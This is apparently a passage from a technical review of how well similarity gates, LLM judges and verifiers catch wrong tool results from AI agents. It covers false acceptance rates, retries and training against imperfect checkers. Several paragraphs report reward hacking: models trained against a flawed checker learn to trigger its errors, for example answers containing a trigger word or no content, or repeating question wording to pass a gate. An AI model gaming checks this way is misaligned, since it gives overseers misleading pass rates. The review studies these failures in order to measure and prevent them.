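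A mistake in scale can add as little as one zero to the text. A missing minus sign may be somewhat easier to detect, since the two models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely could roughly separate negative measurements from positive ones. But the weakest models ordered measurements from −100 to 100 little better than chance, and a minus sign is only one character in a long answer.

Units can cause the gate to reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If a tool returns "2 kilometers", "2000 meters" is correct and "2 meters" is a thousand times too small, yet the wrong answer keeps the same digit and most of the same letters. In a real example, Lyft's accounts list revenue as 3,208,323 (in thousands). The correct restatement, "$3.2 billion", shares few digits with that entry, while "$3,208,323", which wrongly drops the unit, repeats all seven. A strict cutoff may therefore reject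 the correct restatement and accept the wrong one. Lowering the cutoff until it accepts correct conversions would also let more wrong figures through.

These are inferences from tests of embeddings, since neither study ran an agent with a critic. Deng and colleagues used sentences written by a language model and tested only whether a number lies above or below a threshold. Opitz and Michail used bare phrases. Real answers may contain other clues, such as the wrong loan term, which could lower the score. But surrounding text weakened the effect of the number in Deng and colleagues' tests, so results from bare phrases may overstate how well the models handle numbers.

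### Embedding models trained on numbers

Several groups published number-aware models in 2026. In *TabEmbed*, Qiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 embedding models to match requests such as "price less than 50.25" with table rows written as sentences. Their hard negatives were rows that closely resembled the request but broke its condition. On nDCG@10, which is 1 when the top ten results are the best possible ones in the best order, the largest model improved from 0.34 to 0.76 and the smallest from 0.31 to 0.66.

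The smallest model still had difficulty with numbers. It averaged 0.85 on requests about categories, such as "status is active", but only 0.46 on requests about numbers. Qiang and colleagues also checked whether similarity rose or fell as it should when a value crossed the threshold in a request. The original Qwen3 model often showed almost no such relationship, while the retrained one showed a strong one in many cases, but not all.

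Fujimaki and Kato's NumColBERT instead learns to multiply the embeddings of important numbers in a query by a larger factor, so that they count for more in the total score. Its training also rewards numerical matches directly. Its nDCG@10 was 0.59 on financial news and 0.50 on medical records, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 for an ordinary ColBERT model trained on the same data. It remained weak on queries with "less than". In general web search, it kept 95% of ColBERT's performance if its training included web searches, and much less if it didn't. *CONE* (Shrestha, Pyayt and Gubanov, 2026) is designed to preserve a value's unit and the variable it belongs to, the details that the kilometre and Lyft examples depend on.

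These gains are substantial, but they don't solve the critic's problem. TabEmbed and NumColBERT both handle conditions the user states, such as a price under $50.25, but the loan question sets no limit on the payment.

Other designs change how a language model represents numbers when it calculates. *FoNE* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns each number into a single token, and a small model trained this way made no errors on more than 100,000 addition, subtraction and multiplication problems. *GeoNum* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) arranges number embeddings so that numerical distance becomes geometric distance, and it also reports better arithmetic. These methods could help a critic that recalculates the loan payment, but a threshold gate does no arithmetic on the figures it compares.

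## How often do fixed similarity cutoffs accept wrong text?

A similarity score that barely changes when the numbers in a text change is a reason to be wary of threshold gates. Frias measured how many wrong texts such gates let through in working software. A keyword search found 36 possible gates. Frias read 11 of them, and nine compared a cosine similarity with a fixed cutoff. The cutoffs ranged from 0.30 to 0.95.

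Developers use such gates for several kinds of decision. An answer grader in LlamaIndex marks an answer correct if its similarity to a reference answer reaches 0.8. A filter in LangChain, another open-source library, discards a document as redundant at 0.95. Semantic caches, which save answers and reuse them for similar questions, often use a cutoff of 0.8. Frias also audited a "drift guard" in a production system, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60.

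### Varying wording and meaning separately

Reversing a sentence's meaning usually keeps most of its wording, while restating it faithfully often doesn't. A score that tracks only wording will therefore seem to get the meaning backwards on a test set written naturally.

Frias avoided this with a two-by-two design that gives each original sentence four partners. Here is an invented example for the sentence "Reject any payment above the approved limit", with the Jaccard index of each partner.

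| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Refuse any payment above the approved limit (0.75) | If someone tries to send more than we agreed, block the transfer (0.06) |
| Opposite meaning | Accept any payment above the approved limit (0.75) | Let transfers go through even when they exceed the amount we agreed (0.06) |

Comparing the two columns tests whether a score responds to wording, and comparing the two rows tests whether it responds to meaning. The test set had 20 original sentences and 80 pairs. Half the pairs tested whether two hypotheses were really different, and the other half tested whether a rewritten instruction kept its constraint. Frias matched the word overlap without an embedding model, so the choice of pairs couldn't favour any particular model.

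Nine configurations, based on seven embedding models, then scored the pairs. All nine tracked wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000. This is partly because the columns contrasted so sharply, since smaller differences in wording gave 0.62 to 0.93. For meaning, AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The production system's configuration scored 0.535 on the hypotheses and 0.440 on the constraints, about the same as guessing.

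Frias then imitated a carelessly built test set by keeping only two of the four cells, the reversals in close wording and the restatements in distant wording. The AUROC for meaning fell to exactly 0.000 in 13 of 18 cases (nine configurations on two tasks) and never exceeded 0.040. An AUROC of zero means that every reversal scored higher than every true restatement. Some of the same models did fairly well once the wording was equal, so this result alone would wrongly suggest that embeddings rank meaning backwards. Frias nearly published a similar claim, because reversals had moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 comparisons. With word overlap held constant, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36.

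The unbalanced set is still useful because it resembles what a gate receives in practice. This makes it a better guide to how the gate will behave than a balanced set, which shows what information the embeddings contain. For the loan question, the realistic comparison is between a wrong payment stated in the expected wording and the right payment stated in different wording.

The best evidence in favour of embeddings comes from the two strongest configurations, which belong to the bge and mxbai model families. When reversals and paraphrases had the same high word overlap, these configurations separated them with an AUROC of about 0.90 on the hypotheses and 0.79 to 0.82 on the constraints, so embeddings can represent a reversal at least partly. But the best cutoffs for closely and distantly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, and the cosine alone isn't enough to determine which cutoff applies.

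### What the gates let through

The LlamaIndex answer grader compares each answer with a reference. At its standard similarity cutoff of 0.8, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. It accepted correct answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. When two documents disagreed, LangChain's filter dropped one as a duplicate 20% to 90% of the time.

Frias also ran all nine configurations at five cutoffs found in real software or vendors' advice, and scored them by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of correct texts accepted and the share of wrong texts rejected, so a gate that accepts everything scores 0.5. The median score was 0.525 and the best was 0.700.

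The drift guard accepted all 56 instructions whose meaning had changed. In one of them, "Withhold the study drug" from participants with chest tightness became "Administer the study drug", with a similarity score of 0.961. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.832, far above the cutoff of 0.60. The guard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, so a developer who tested it only on those would have seen no errors.

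For some kinds of change, the similarity scores did worse than chance. In the table below, AUROC is the chance that a changed instruction scores as less similar to the original than a faithful rewrite does.

| Kind of change | Original test set | Separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
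| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The similarity scores were near chance on negation, the usual example of what embeddings miss, and much worse on changed quantities. On the separately written set, an instruction with a wrong quantity scored as less similar to the original than a faithful rewrite did in only one of fifteen comparisons. A gate that uses these scores will tend to rate a wrong number in the original wording higher than the right number in new wording.

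The developers' own tests would not have exposed this. Frias read the test suites of four framework components and found no case in which two texts shared wording but required different decisions.

### Attempts to repair the gate

Frias tried three repairs on the two test sets written for the drift guard. The first replaced the embedding model with mxbai, one of the two best in the balanced test. Its AUROC was 0.485 on the original set and 0.433 on the separately written one, where 0.5 is chance. The second gave the gate the word overlap as well as the cosine, so that it could adjust for similar wording. Frias had predicted that this repair would work, but it scored 0.750 on the original set and 0.533 on the other. The third used an entailment model, a classifier that reads two texts together and estimates whether one follows from the other. It scored 0.831 on the original set and 0.533 on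 the other.

The second failure is the most instructive because the link between wording and meaning had changed with the writing session, so a correction fitted to one set didn't suit the other. In the original set, faithful rewrites had a word overlap of 0.11 to 0.50 with their source texts, compared with 0.06 to 0.79 in the other set. A team that tested the repaired gate only on its own examples would have seen a score of 0.750 and released a gate that performed close to chance on the other set.

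These numbers come from small samples. Each cell of the balanced design had ten pairs per task, and most of the separate results for meaning are compatible with chance. The answer grader's range of 42.5% to 85% fits 17 to 34 acceptances among the 40 opposite-meaning pairs, so another set of pairs could shift it a lot. One person labelled everything, one language model generated the texts, and most of the texts are short instructions in the style of software or clinical documents. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. There is strong evidence that this drift guard didn't work, but the exact acceptance rates may not carry over to other gates.

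### Swapped answers and errors that models write

The way testers produce their wrong examples can make a gate look better as well as worse. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) studied detectors for hallucinations, meaning answers that the retrieved source doesn't support. The main detector averaged three scores: the embedding similarity between the answer and the closest source sentence, an entailment model's verdict, and word overlap. Sinha set the cutoff so that the detector should catch 95% of hallucinations, then counted how many faithful answers it flagged by mistake.

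| Detector and test answers | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity detector, answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| Similarity detector, answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| Similarity detector, answers from several language models | about 95% (target) | 88% |
| Similarity detector, biographies written by GPT-3 | about 95% (target) | 50% |
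| GPT-4o-mini as judge, answers written by ChatGPT | 67% | 7% |

A swapped answer comes from a different document, so it is usually on a different topic and easy to detect. ChatGPT's errors stay on topic and sound plausible. Shuffling answers between questions therefore tests whether a gate can recognize the topic.

Sinha calls the last column the false positive rate, which is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that pass. On the ChatGPT answers, the false acceptance rate was 5.5% because Sinha chose the cutoff to keep it low. But at that cutoff the detector also rejected every faithful answer, so the only answers it accepted were hallucinations.

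With the entailment model, this happened because the scores for hallucinations fell into two groups, one near 0 and another near 1. Hallucinations averaged 0.41 and faithful answers 0.93, but catching 95% of the hallucinations required a cutoff of about 0.999, and almost every faithful answer scored below that.

A less demanding target would have given a much better result. The averages and spreads that Sinha reports imply that a cutoff of 0.5 on the entailment score would catch at least half of the hallucinations and flag at most 13% of the faithful answers. The similarity detector was compared with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that simply answered "faithful" or "hallucination". GPT-4o-mini flagged only 7% of faithful answers, but it missed a third of the hallucinations, so it did not meet the 95% target that made the similarity detector's results so poor.

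Two versions of the paper appeared a day apart, with inconsistent results for the judge. The later one omits the 67% figure and gives the judge an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct, so a judge that catches only 67% of hallucinations can't score above about 0.80. The judge was probably better than the similarity detector, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

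Sinha's labels also concern fidelity, not correctness, so even a perfect detector would accept the wrong loan answer.

### Why moving the cutoff doesn't separate the answers

Developers often respond to bad acceptance rates by adjusting the cutoff. This can help if the cutoff is in the wrong place, but no cutoff can separate correct and wrong answers whose scores overlap.

Suppose correct answers have an average similarity of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.80, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The AUROC is then 0.76, which many developers would consider respectable.

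| Cutoff | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.80 | 84% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 16% | 2% |

Raising the cutoff always lowers both columns. A cutoff of about 0.916 would bring false acceptance down to 1%, but the gate would then reject 91% of the correct answers. The developer needs a different score to improve one column without worsening the other.

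*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of semantic caches, points out that if an invalid match scores at least as high as a valid one, every cutoff that accepts the valid match also accepts the invalid one. The same applies to a critic: if the wrong answer "The monthly payment on the loan is $2,025.26" scores higher than the correct answer "You would owe $1,438.92 each month", no minimum score can accept the correct answer and reject the wrong one.

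Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, found this overlap in semantic caching when they plotted similarity scores for 45,000 samples from a classification benchmark. Correct and incorrect matches covered much the same range, and the best cutoff varied widely from one saved prompt to another. Their system therefore learns a separate cutoff for each saved prompt. When a match is uncertain, the system has the language model generate a fresh answer, compares it with the saved one and updates the cutoff. In their experiments, the system stayed within user-set error limits and made up to 26 times fewer errors than other caches.

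That limit, however, covers how often the cache disagrees with the language model, not how often it is wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) ran the same type of cache and compared the reused answers with the true ones. Between 62% and 92% were wrong, because the model's fresh answers were wrong about as often. A developer who tunes a critic's cutoff to match another model's verdicts would have the same problem.

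Some researchers use a similarity cutoff to create the labels that hallucination detectors are scored against. *BEACON* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, labels an answer correct if its cosine similarity to any reference answer exceeds 0.85, and acknowledges that this can miss subtle factual errors. An answer that is right except for one figure may therefore be labeled correct, and a detector that flags it would be marked wrong.

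A gate can fail because its cutoff is badly placed or because no cutoff would give it enough precision. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) distinguishes between these problems, and an older experiment contains examples of both. In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) used the cosine similarity between question and answer as a baseline for their own method. With the OpenAI embedding model ada002, they accepted an answer if the similarity reached 0.91, a cutoff they had chosen using pairs of similar and dissimilar questions from Quora.

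On questions about film casts, balanced accuracy was 0.500 to 0.501, no better than accepting or rejecting every answer. But the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77, so the scores contained some information and a better cutoff would have helped. On questions about a book's author and year of publication, the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.64, so no cutoff could have worked well. The baseline did best on capital cities, which are well-known facts. For answers from two Llama-2 models, its AUROC was 0.95 to 0.97 and its balanced accuracy was 0.82 to 0.85.

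Yehuda and colleagues' method has language models reconstruct the question from the answer, much as the Ragas relevancy metric does. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.81 on film casts, but it could miss a cast list with one invented actor because the other names still identified the film.

### What a similarity gate can still do

A similarity gate works best on errors that change the subject. If the agent asks for a loan payment and receives a weather report, the two texts have little in common, and Sinha's results with swapped answers suggest that a gate can catch most such mix-ups without rejecting good answers. It may also catch a login page or server message returned in place of a result. For an empty output, checking the text's length is simpler and more reliable. Wrong text on the right subject, or a similar one, is harder to catch. "I could not calculate the monthly payment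 on the loan" contains no result but repeats most of the question, and an answer about Uber's revenue may score well against a question about Lyft's.

The cutoff should be low for this purpose, but developers have to set it separately for each embedding model. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) used a cosine cutoff of 0.55 with a MiniLM model and 0.85 with gte-base. To choose a value, a developer can score deliberately mismatched questions and answers with the chosen model and set the cutoff above most of those scores.

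Similarity also suits tasks in which the two texts should say the same thing in similar words. In *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025), a tuned cutoff of 0.80 separated duplicate questions from other pairs, with little overlap between the two groups. This seems to conflict with Schroeder and colleagues' results, but a working cache compares each new question with the most similar saved one, so its wrong matches tend to be near misses. Frias recommends using cosine gates to detect changed wording. An agent could use one to notice that its third attempt is almost the same text as its second.

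The main reason to keep a similarity cutoff in front of a better critic is to save time and money. Sinha's similarity detector took 12 milliseconds per answer, while GPT-4o-mini took 1.8 seconds. The price difference is less clear, since one version of the paper lists GPT-4o-mini at about $15 per 1,000 answers and the other at about $0.10.

It is safer to use the similarity cutoff only to reject obvious failures, and to send every answer that passes to a critic that examines the content. Sinha suggests sending only flagged or uncertain answers to a language model. That would save money, but the most convincing hallucinations have high similarity scores and would never reach the model.

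Before relying on a gate, developers can test it with pairs of sentences that share their wording but differ in a quantity, and with pairs that agree but share few words. Frias advises against using only examples written by the people who built the gate. For the loan calculator, one such test compares two answers with the reference "The monthly payment on the loan is $1,438.92". The gate should accept "You would owe $1,438.92 each month" and reject "The monthly payment on the loan is $2,025.26".

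## How much should a pass raise confidence in the result?

Testing a critic on results known to be right or wrong measures its false acceptance rate and its true acceptance rate, the share of correct results it accepts. A user who sees a pass needs to know the critic's precision, the share of accepted results that are correct. Precision depends on both rates and on how often the agent is right before any check.

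### From acceptance rates to precision

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, of which 800 are correct, and the critic accepts 95% of the correct results and 40% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 760 correct results and 80 wrong ones, so 760 of the 840 accepted results are correct, a precision of 90.5%. In general,

precision = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of results that are correct before the check, t the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. The calculation is easier with odds, the number of correct results for each wrong one:

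odds after a pass = odds before × t / f.

Here t/f is 0.95/0.40, or 2.375, so a pass raises the odds that a result is correct from 4:1 to 9.5:1. If only 500 of the 1,000 results are correct, the same pass raises the odds from 1:1 to 2.375:1, and precision is 70.4%. If the critic accepts 95% of correct results and 95% of wrong ones, t/f is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The drift guard that Frias audited also had a t/f of 1, because it accepted every changed instruction and every faithful one.

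*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which compares 37 models, defines "verifier gain" as precision minus the solver's accuracy. Here, the solver's accuracy is the share of the agent's results that are correct before the check. The table gives both measures for the invented critic, and the precision of a stricter critic that accepts only 5% of wrong results.

| Correct results per 1,000 | Precision (40% of wrong results accepted) | Verifier gain | Precision (5% of wrong results accepted) |
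|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 95.5% | 5.5 points | 99.4% |
| 800 | 90.5% | 10.5 points | 98.7% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 20.4 points | 95.0% |
| 100 | 20.9% | 10.9 points | 67.9% |

The gain is larger with 500 correct results than with 800, although a pass is less trustworthy with 500. Developers can use the gain to decide whether the critic is worth running, but a user deciding whether to rely on the figure needs the precision. To reach 99% precision, the critic could accept at most 3.8% of the wrong results if 80% of all results were correct, and just under 1% if half were.

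Real critics can be weaker than the invented one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A pass from such a judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.84, which would raise confidence from 80% to 88%.

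### Why the rates change with the agent

A critic's false acceptance rate depends on the agent it checks, because different agents make different mistakes. Iyengar measured this on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, using the benchmark's original tests as the critic and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were wrong. Wrong programs from stronger models were harder to detect. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

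*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that weaker models produce more false positives on the same benchmark. This and Iyengar's finding can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because Stroebl and colleagues counted the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar counted the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs, 83% of its accepted programs are correct. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs, 97% of its accepted programs are correct. The strong model's wrong programs pass six times as often, but it writes only an eighth as many of them.

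*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the general rule for a critic that accepts every correct answer and a fixed fraction of wrong ones. The weaker the solver, the larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong. An agent that is right 95% of the time on simple lookups may be right only half the time on long calculations, so a developer should estimate the critic's precision separately for each kind of task.

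### Does a second pass help?

If two critics had the invented critic's rates and made independent errors, two passes would multiply the odds by 2.375 twice, raising confidence from 80% to 95.8%. In practice, a wrong answer that gets past one critic often gets past the next. Iyengar found that a third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Taking a majority vote over nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of these two rates, t/f, fell slightly from 1.84 to 1.79, so a majority pass was no stronger evidence than a single pass. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased that of correct ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, nine calls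 instead of one raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. Extra votes reinforce the verdict that the judge already gives most often, whether it is right or wrong, so they make a pass more trustworthy only if they raise t/f.

### Retries

Most agents try again after a rejection. Suppose that every attempt at a question has the same chance of being correct and that the attempts are independent. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The first attempt ends the process with a correct answer with probability a, the second with probability (1 − s) × a, the third with probability (1 − s)² × a, and so on. With unlimited attempts, these add up to a/s, which is the precision. For N attempts, Iyengar gives

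chance of a correct accepted answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

In the invented case a is 0.76 and s is 0.84, so the chance is 76% after one attempt, 88% after two and 90.1% after three. It can never exceed 90.5%. Lu and colleagues tested the prediction on 144 pairs of solver and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the measured improvement much better at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because it is the limit that the improvement approaches as attempts increase.

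But questions differ in difficulty, and an agent may make the same mistake every time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from one mathematics benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost always fails on 44 of the 128 problems.

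Suppose an agent misreads the loan question in every attempt and enters a term of 15 years, and the critic rejects each wrong answer with probability 0.6, independently. The critic rejects all of five attempts with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, so the user receives a wrong payment with probability 92%. With the four attempts (one plus three retries) that Jin and colleagues' system allows, the probability would still be 87%.

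Now suppose the agent always answers the same 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and misreads the other 200. The next table shows the expected number of passes in each round.

| Attempt | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct share of this round's passes | Correct share of all passes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 80 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 38 | 48 | 44.2% | 86.2% |
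| 3 | 1.9 | 28.8 | 6.2% | 83.6% |

After five attempts, 81.3% of all passes are correct. With unlimited attempts, the share falls to 80%, which is the agent's accuracy without any critic. The limit a/s still holds for each question, but the agent's chance of being right is 100% on the 800 questions and 0% on the 200, which averages to 80%. The precision of 90.5% applies only to the first attempt, and a pass on the third attempt deserves very little confidence. An agent should therefore record how many rejections came before a pass.

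This example is pessimistic because it assumes the verdicts are independent. A threshold gate always gives the same text the same score, so resubmitting an identical answer can't change the outcome. Language models' verdicts vary more, but some wrong answers are consistently more convincing than others. If half the wrong answers had a 10% chance of passing on each attempt and the other half had a 70% chance, the average would still be 40%, but the overall chance of a pass within five attempts would be 70% instead of 92%.

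Stroebl and colleagues (2024) had models write programs until one passed the tests. They found that later passes were more likely to be wrong, because the easy tasks were already solved and the hard ones remained. They also found that a weak model can't match a strong one through retries if the weak model's precision is below the strong model's single-attempt accuracy.

Their paper also penalizes wrong answers. When a false pass lost four times as much as a correct answer gained, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they tested, even with no penalty for computing. In the table above, the same penalty would make one attempt the best limit, because the first round gains 760 and loses 4 × 80 = 320, while the second gains 38 and loses 4 × 48 = 192.

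On hard problems, even a critic that rarely accepts a wrong answer can pass more wrong answers than correct ones. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, simulated a critic that accepted 5% of wrong answers, using stored answers to 128 mathematics problems from Pythia-1.4B, which was right in 1.3% of attempts. The problems shared a budget averaging 16 attempts each, and each problem left the pool once the critic accepted an answer. The critic accepted a correct answer for 12.7% of the problems and a wrong one for 79.4%. For a problem that the model can never solve, 16 attempts at a 5% false acceptance rate give a 56% chance of a false pass. The simulated share was higher because unused attempts from finished problems went to unfinished ones. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, 15.4% of the problems ended with a wrong accepted answer.

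A current agent would solve far more of these problems, but it will still meet some questions it can't answer, and those will use up its retries. Real critics may also be least informative on those questions. Bae examined nine reward models, which are trained to score answers, on GPQA questions that the answering model solved less than 20% of the time. Their AUROC was 0.44 to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

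### Critics that become more lenient

A critic that rejects everything stops an agent from finishing, so some designs relax the check after repeated failures. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language models that turns engineering problems into optimization programs and solves them. One model, the verifier, compares the program with the original problem. After more than five consecutive failures, the software adds an instruction to relax the verification standards. After more than eight, it replaces this with a stronger instruction to report a mismatch only for fundamental errors.

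There is a reasonable case for relaxing the verifier's instructions. The verifier may have rejected a sound program over a difference in style, or an earlier version may have been too strict to have any solution. The verifier also seems to help overall, because the share of feasible solutions dropped sharply when the researchers removed it. They define a feasible solution as one that respects the problem's data and all its mandatory constraints, and human experts confirmed which solutions were feasible. But the ablation removed the whole verifier, so it can't show whether the relaxed instructions helped.

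The relaxation comes when answers are least likely to be correct. In the table above, 80% of answers were correct before the first check, but only 25% of those that had failed once and 2.7% of those that had failed twice. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers at first, 30% after six failures and 60% after nine. An agent that is wrong every time then has a 93% chance of passing within ten attempts, compared with 65% if the rate stays at 10%. These acceptance rates are invented, because Zhou and colleagues don't report how often their verifier accepts wrong programs at each stage.

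Repeated rejections are weaker evidence of an error if the critic often rejects the same correct answer. A developer can check this by reviewing a sample of results that failed several times. Until then, it is safer for the agent to ask the user for clarification or report that it found no reliable answer than to lower the standard.

### Training a model against a lenient critic

Developers also use critics to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to a question, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted responses more likely. If the checker accepts wrong answers, training rewards them too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

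Random errors mostly slow learning. In a simplified account of training, they multiply the training signal by t − f, which is 0.55 for the invented critic. If t and f are equal, the model learns nothing, and if f is larger, it gets worse. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Other models are less robust. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

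A checker's errors do much more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a certain word. The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, while a model trained with an accurate checker reached 85.6%. Gupta and Joshi also report that some language-model judges accept answers with no content.

A threshold gate would be risky to use as a training reward for the same reason. Its score rises with shared wording, so a model could learn to repeat more of the question whether or not its figure was correct. The pass rate would rise, and the developer might mistake that for progress.

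Training with a lenient checker doesn't always make a model worse, but it can make the pass rate misleading. One study in the survey trained a model with incomplete programming tests. The reward rose by about 8 points during training, but accuracy on held-out tasks barely changed.

Measurements of a critic can also become outdated when the agent's model is trained further. In one study, a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% from a strong one. If 80% of results were correct and the verifier accepted 95% of those in both cases, the share of accepted results that were correct would fall from 92% to 82%. A developer should measure the rates again whenever the agent's model changes.

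It is unclear how far these results apply to agents that call tools. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers that judge agents' work.

### Measuring false acceptance

To measure the false acceptance rate, a developer can take correct runs of the agent on questions with known answers, insert one error into each run, and count how many of the results the critic accepts. Running the critic on the original results, and on correct results in different wording, gives the true acceptance rate.

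The edit that introduces an error should change as little as possible, or the critic may react to clumsy wording instead of the error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), a study of how errors spread between agents, uses a language model to make "a minimal fluent edit", leave unrelated content alone and describe what it changed. For factual errors, the model changes a concrete detail such as a date or quantity.

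The result of a test also depends on where the error is inserted. Suppose a developer replaces the calculator's correct output with $2,025.26 but leaves a term of 30 years in the recorded arguments. A critic that recalculates the payment will notice the conflict. If the agent itself enters 15 years by mistake, the arguments and the output agree, and the same critic may accept both. To test for a wrong argument, the developer should change the argument and run the tool again. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) inserts valid but wrong arguments in this way and compares each run with a clean one.

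A critic's false acceptance rate should be measured separately for each type of error, because the overall rate depends on how common each type is. Suppose a critic accepts 2% of copying errors and 80% of wrong arguments. On a test with equal numbers of each, its false acceptance rate would be 41%. If nine out of ten errors in real use are wrong arguments, the rate there is 72%. If 80% of results are correct and the critic accepts 95% of those, then 84% of the results it accepts are correct, compared with the 90% estimated from the test.

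### How many errors to insert

If a critic accepts 5% of wrong results, the chance that it rejects all 59 in an independent sample is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. So if none of 59 wrong results passes, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the critic accepts less than 5% of them. If one passes, the same conclusion requires 93 samples. Showing that the acceptance rate is below 1% requires 299 samples with no passes. When none passes, dividing 3 by the number of samples gives an approximate upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence.

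Testing all six types of error from the loan example to the 5% standard takes at least 354 wrong results, 59 for each type. They should come from different questions, because if 59 loan questions differ only in the amount, the critic may catch every error or miss every one.

A small test gives a less certain estimate of how often wrong results pass when the critic is lenient. If 24 of 59 wrong results pass, the estimated rate is 41%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 53%. If 80% of all results are correct and the critic passes 95% of those, its precision could be between 88% and 93%. A test of this size is enough to show that the critic needs improvement, but too small to compare it with a slightly different one.

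### Do inserted errors represent real ones?

The sample size calculation assumes that the inserted errors resemble the agent's own. Several 2026 works examine parts of this problem, but none settles it for critics of tool results.

*SSCBench* (2026) tests agents on simulated retail and airline tasks, and inserts a fault only if the agent has already solved the task without one. It studies whether the agent receives information that contradicts the fault before relying on it. An agent may adopt a false fact when nothing available contradicts it, but reject the same fact when a later record exposes it. A test of a critic should likewise supply the information the critic would have in real use.

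*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares using fixed rules and using a language model to insert faults into OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. The language model could use the surrounding code to produce defects that would otherwise need a specially written rule. But it sometimes made several changes at once or replaced too much of the original code. Such errors may be easier for a critic to catch than real ones.

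Research on training gives a reason to doubt simple simulations of verifier errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies errors already present in a working set of tests, because earlier experiments had mostly inserted artificial ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that controlled errors don't capture every way a verifier can fail, and it also trains models against a language model that predicts test results. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage from random errors in that study depended on how the researchers inserted them. Reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of responses lowered performance by no more than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Training against a small verifier stalled at a reward of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a larger one.

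Inserted errors are still useful for finding types of mistake that a critic misses. To estimate precision in actual use, a developer can also have a person recalculate a random sample of accepted results. If a sample of 59 contains no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted results are wrong. This check covers real errors at the rates they occur in use, and it doesn't require an estimate of either acceptance rate.

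## Can a critic that reasons catch a wrong tool result?

A language model that reasons through the evidence can detect errors that a similarity score can't, such as a loan term of 15 years when the user asked for 30. Whether it detects them depends largely on the information it receives. The table compares four cases for two errors, the wrong loan term and a wrong revenue figure in a company database.

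| What the critic receives | Can it catch the wrong loan term? | Can it catch the wrong revenue figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Yes, if it calculates the payment itself | Only if it remembers the true figure |
| The same plus a reference text | Yes, if the text contains $1,438.92 | Yes, if the text contains the true figure |
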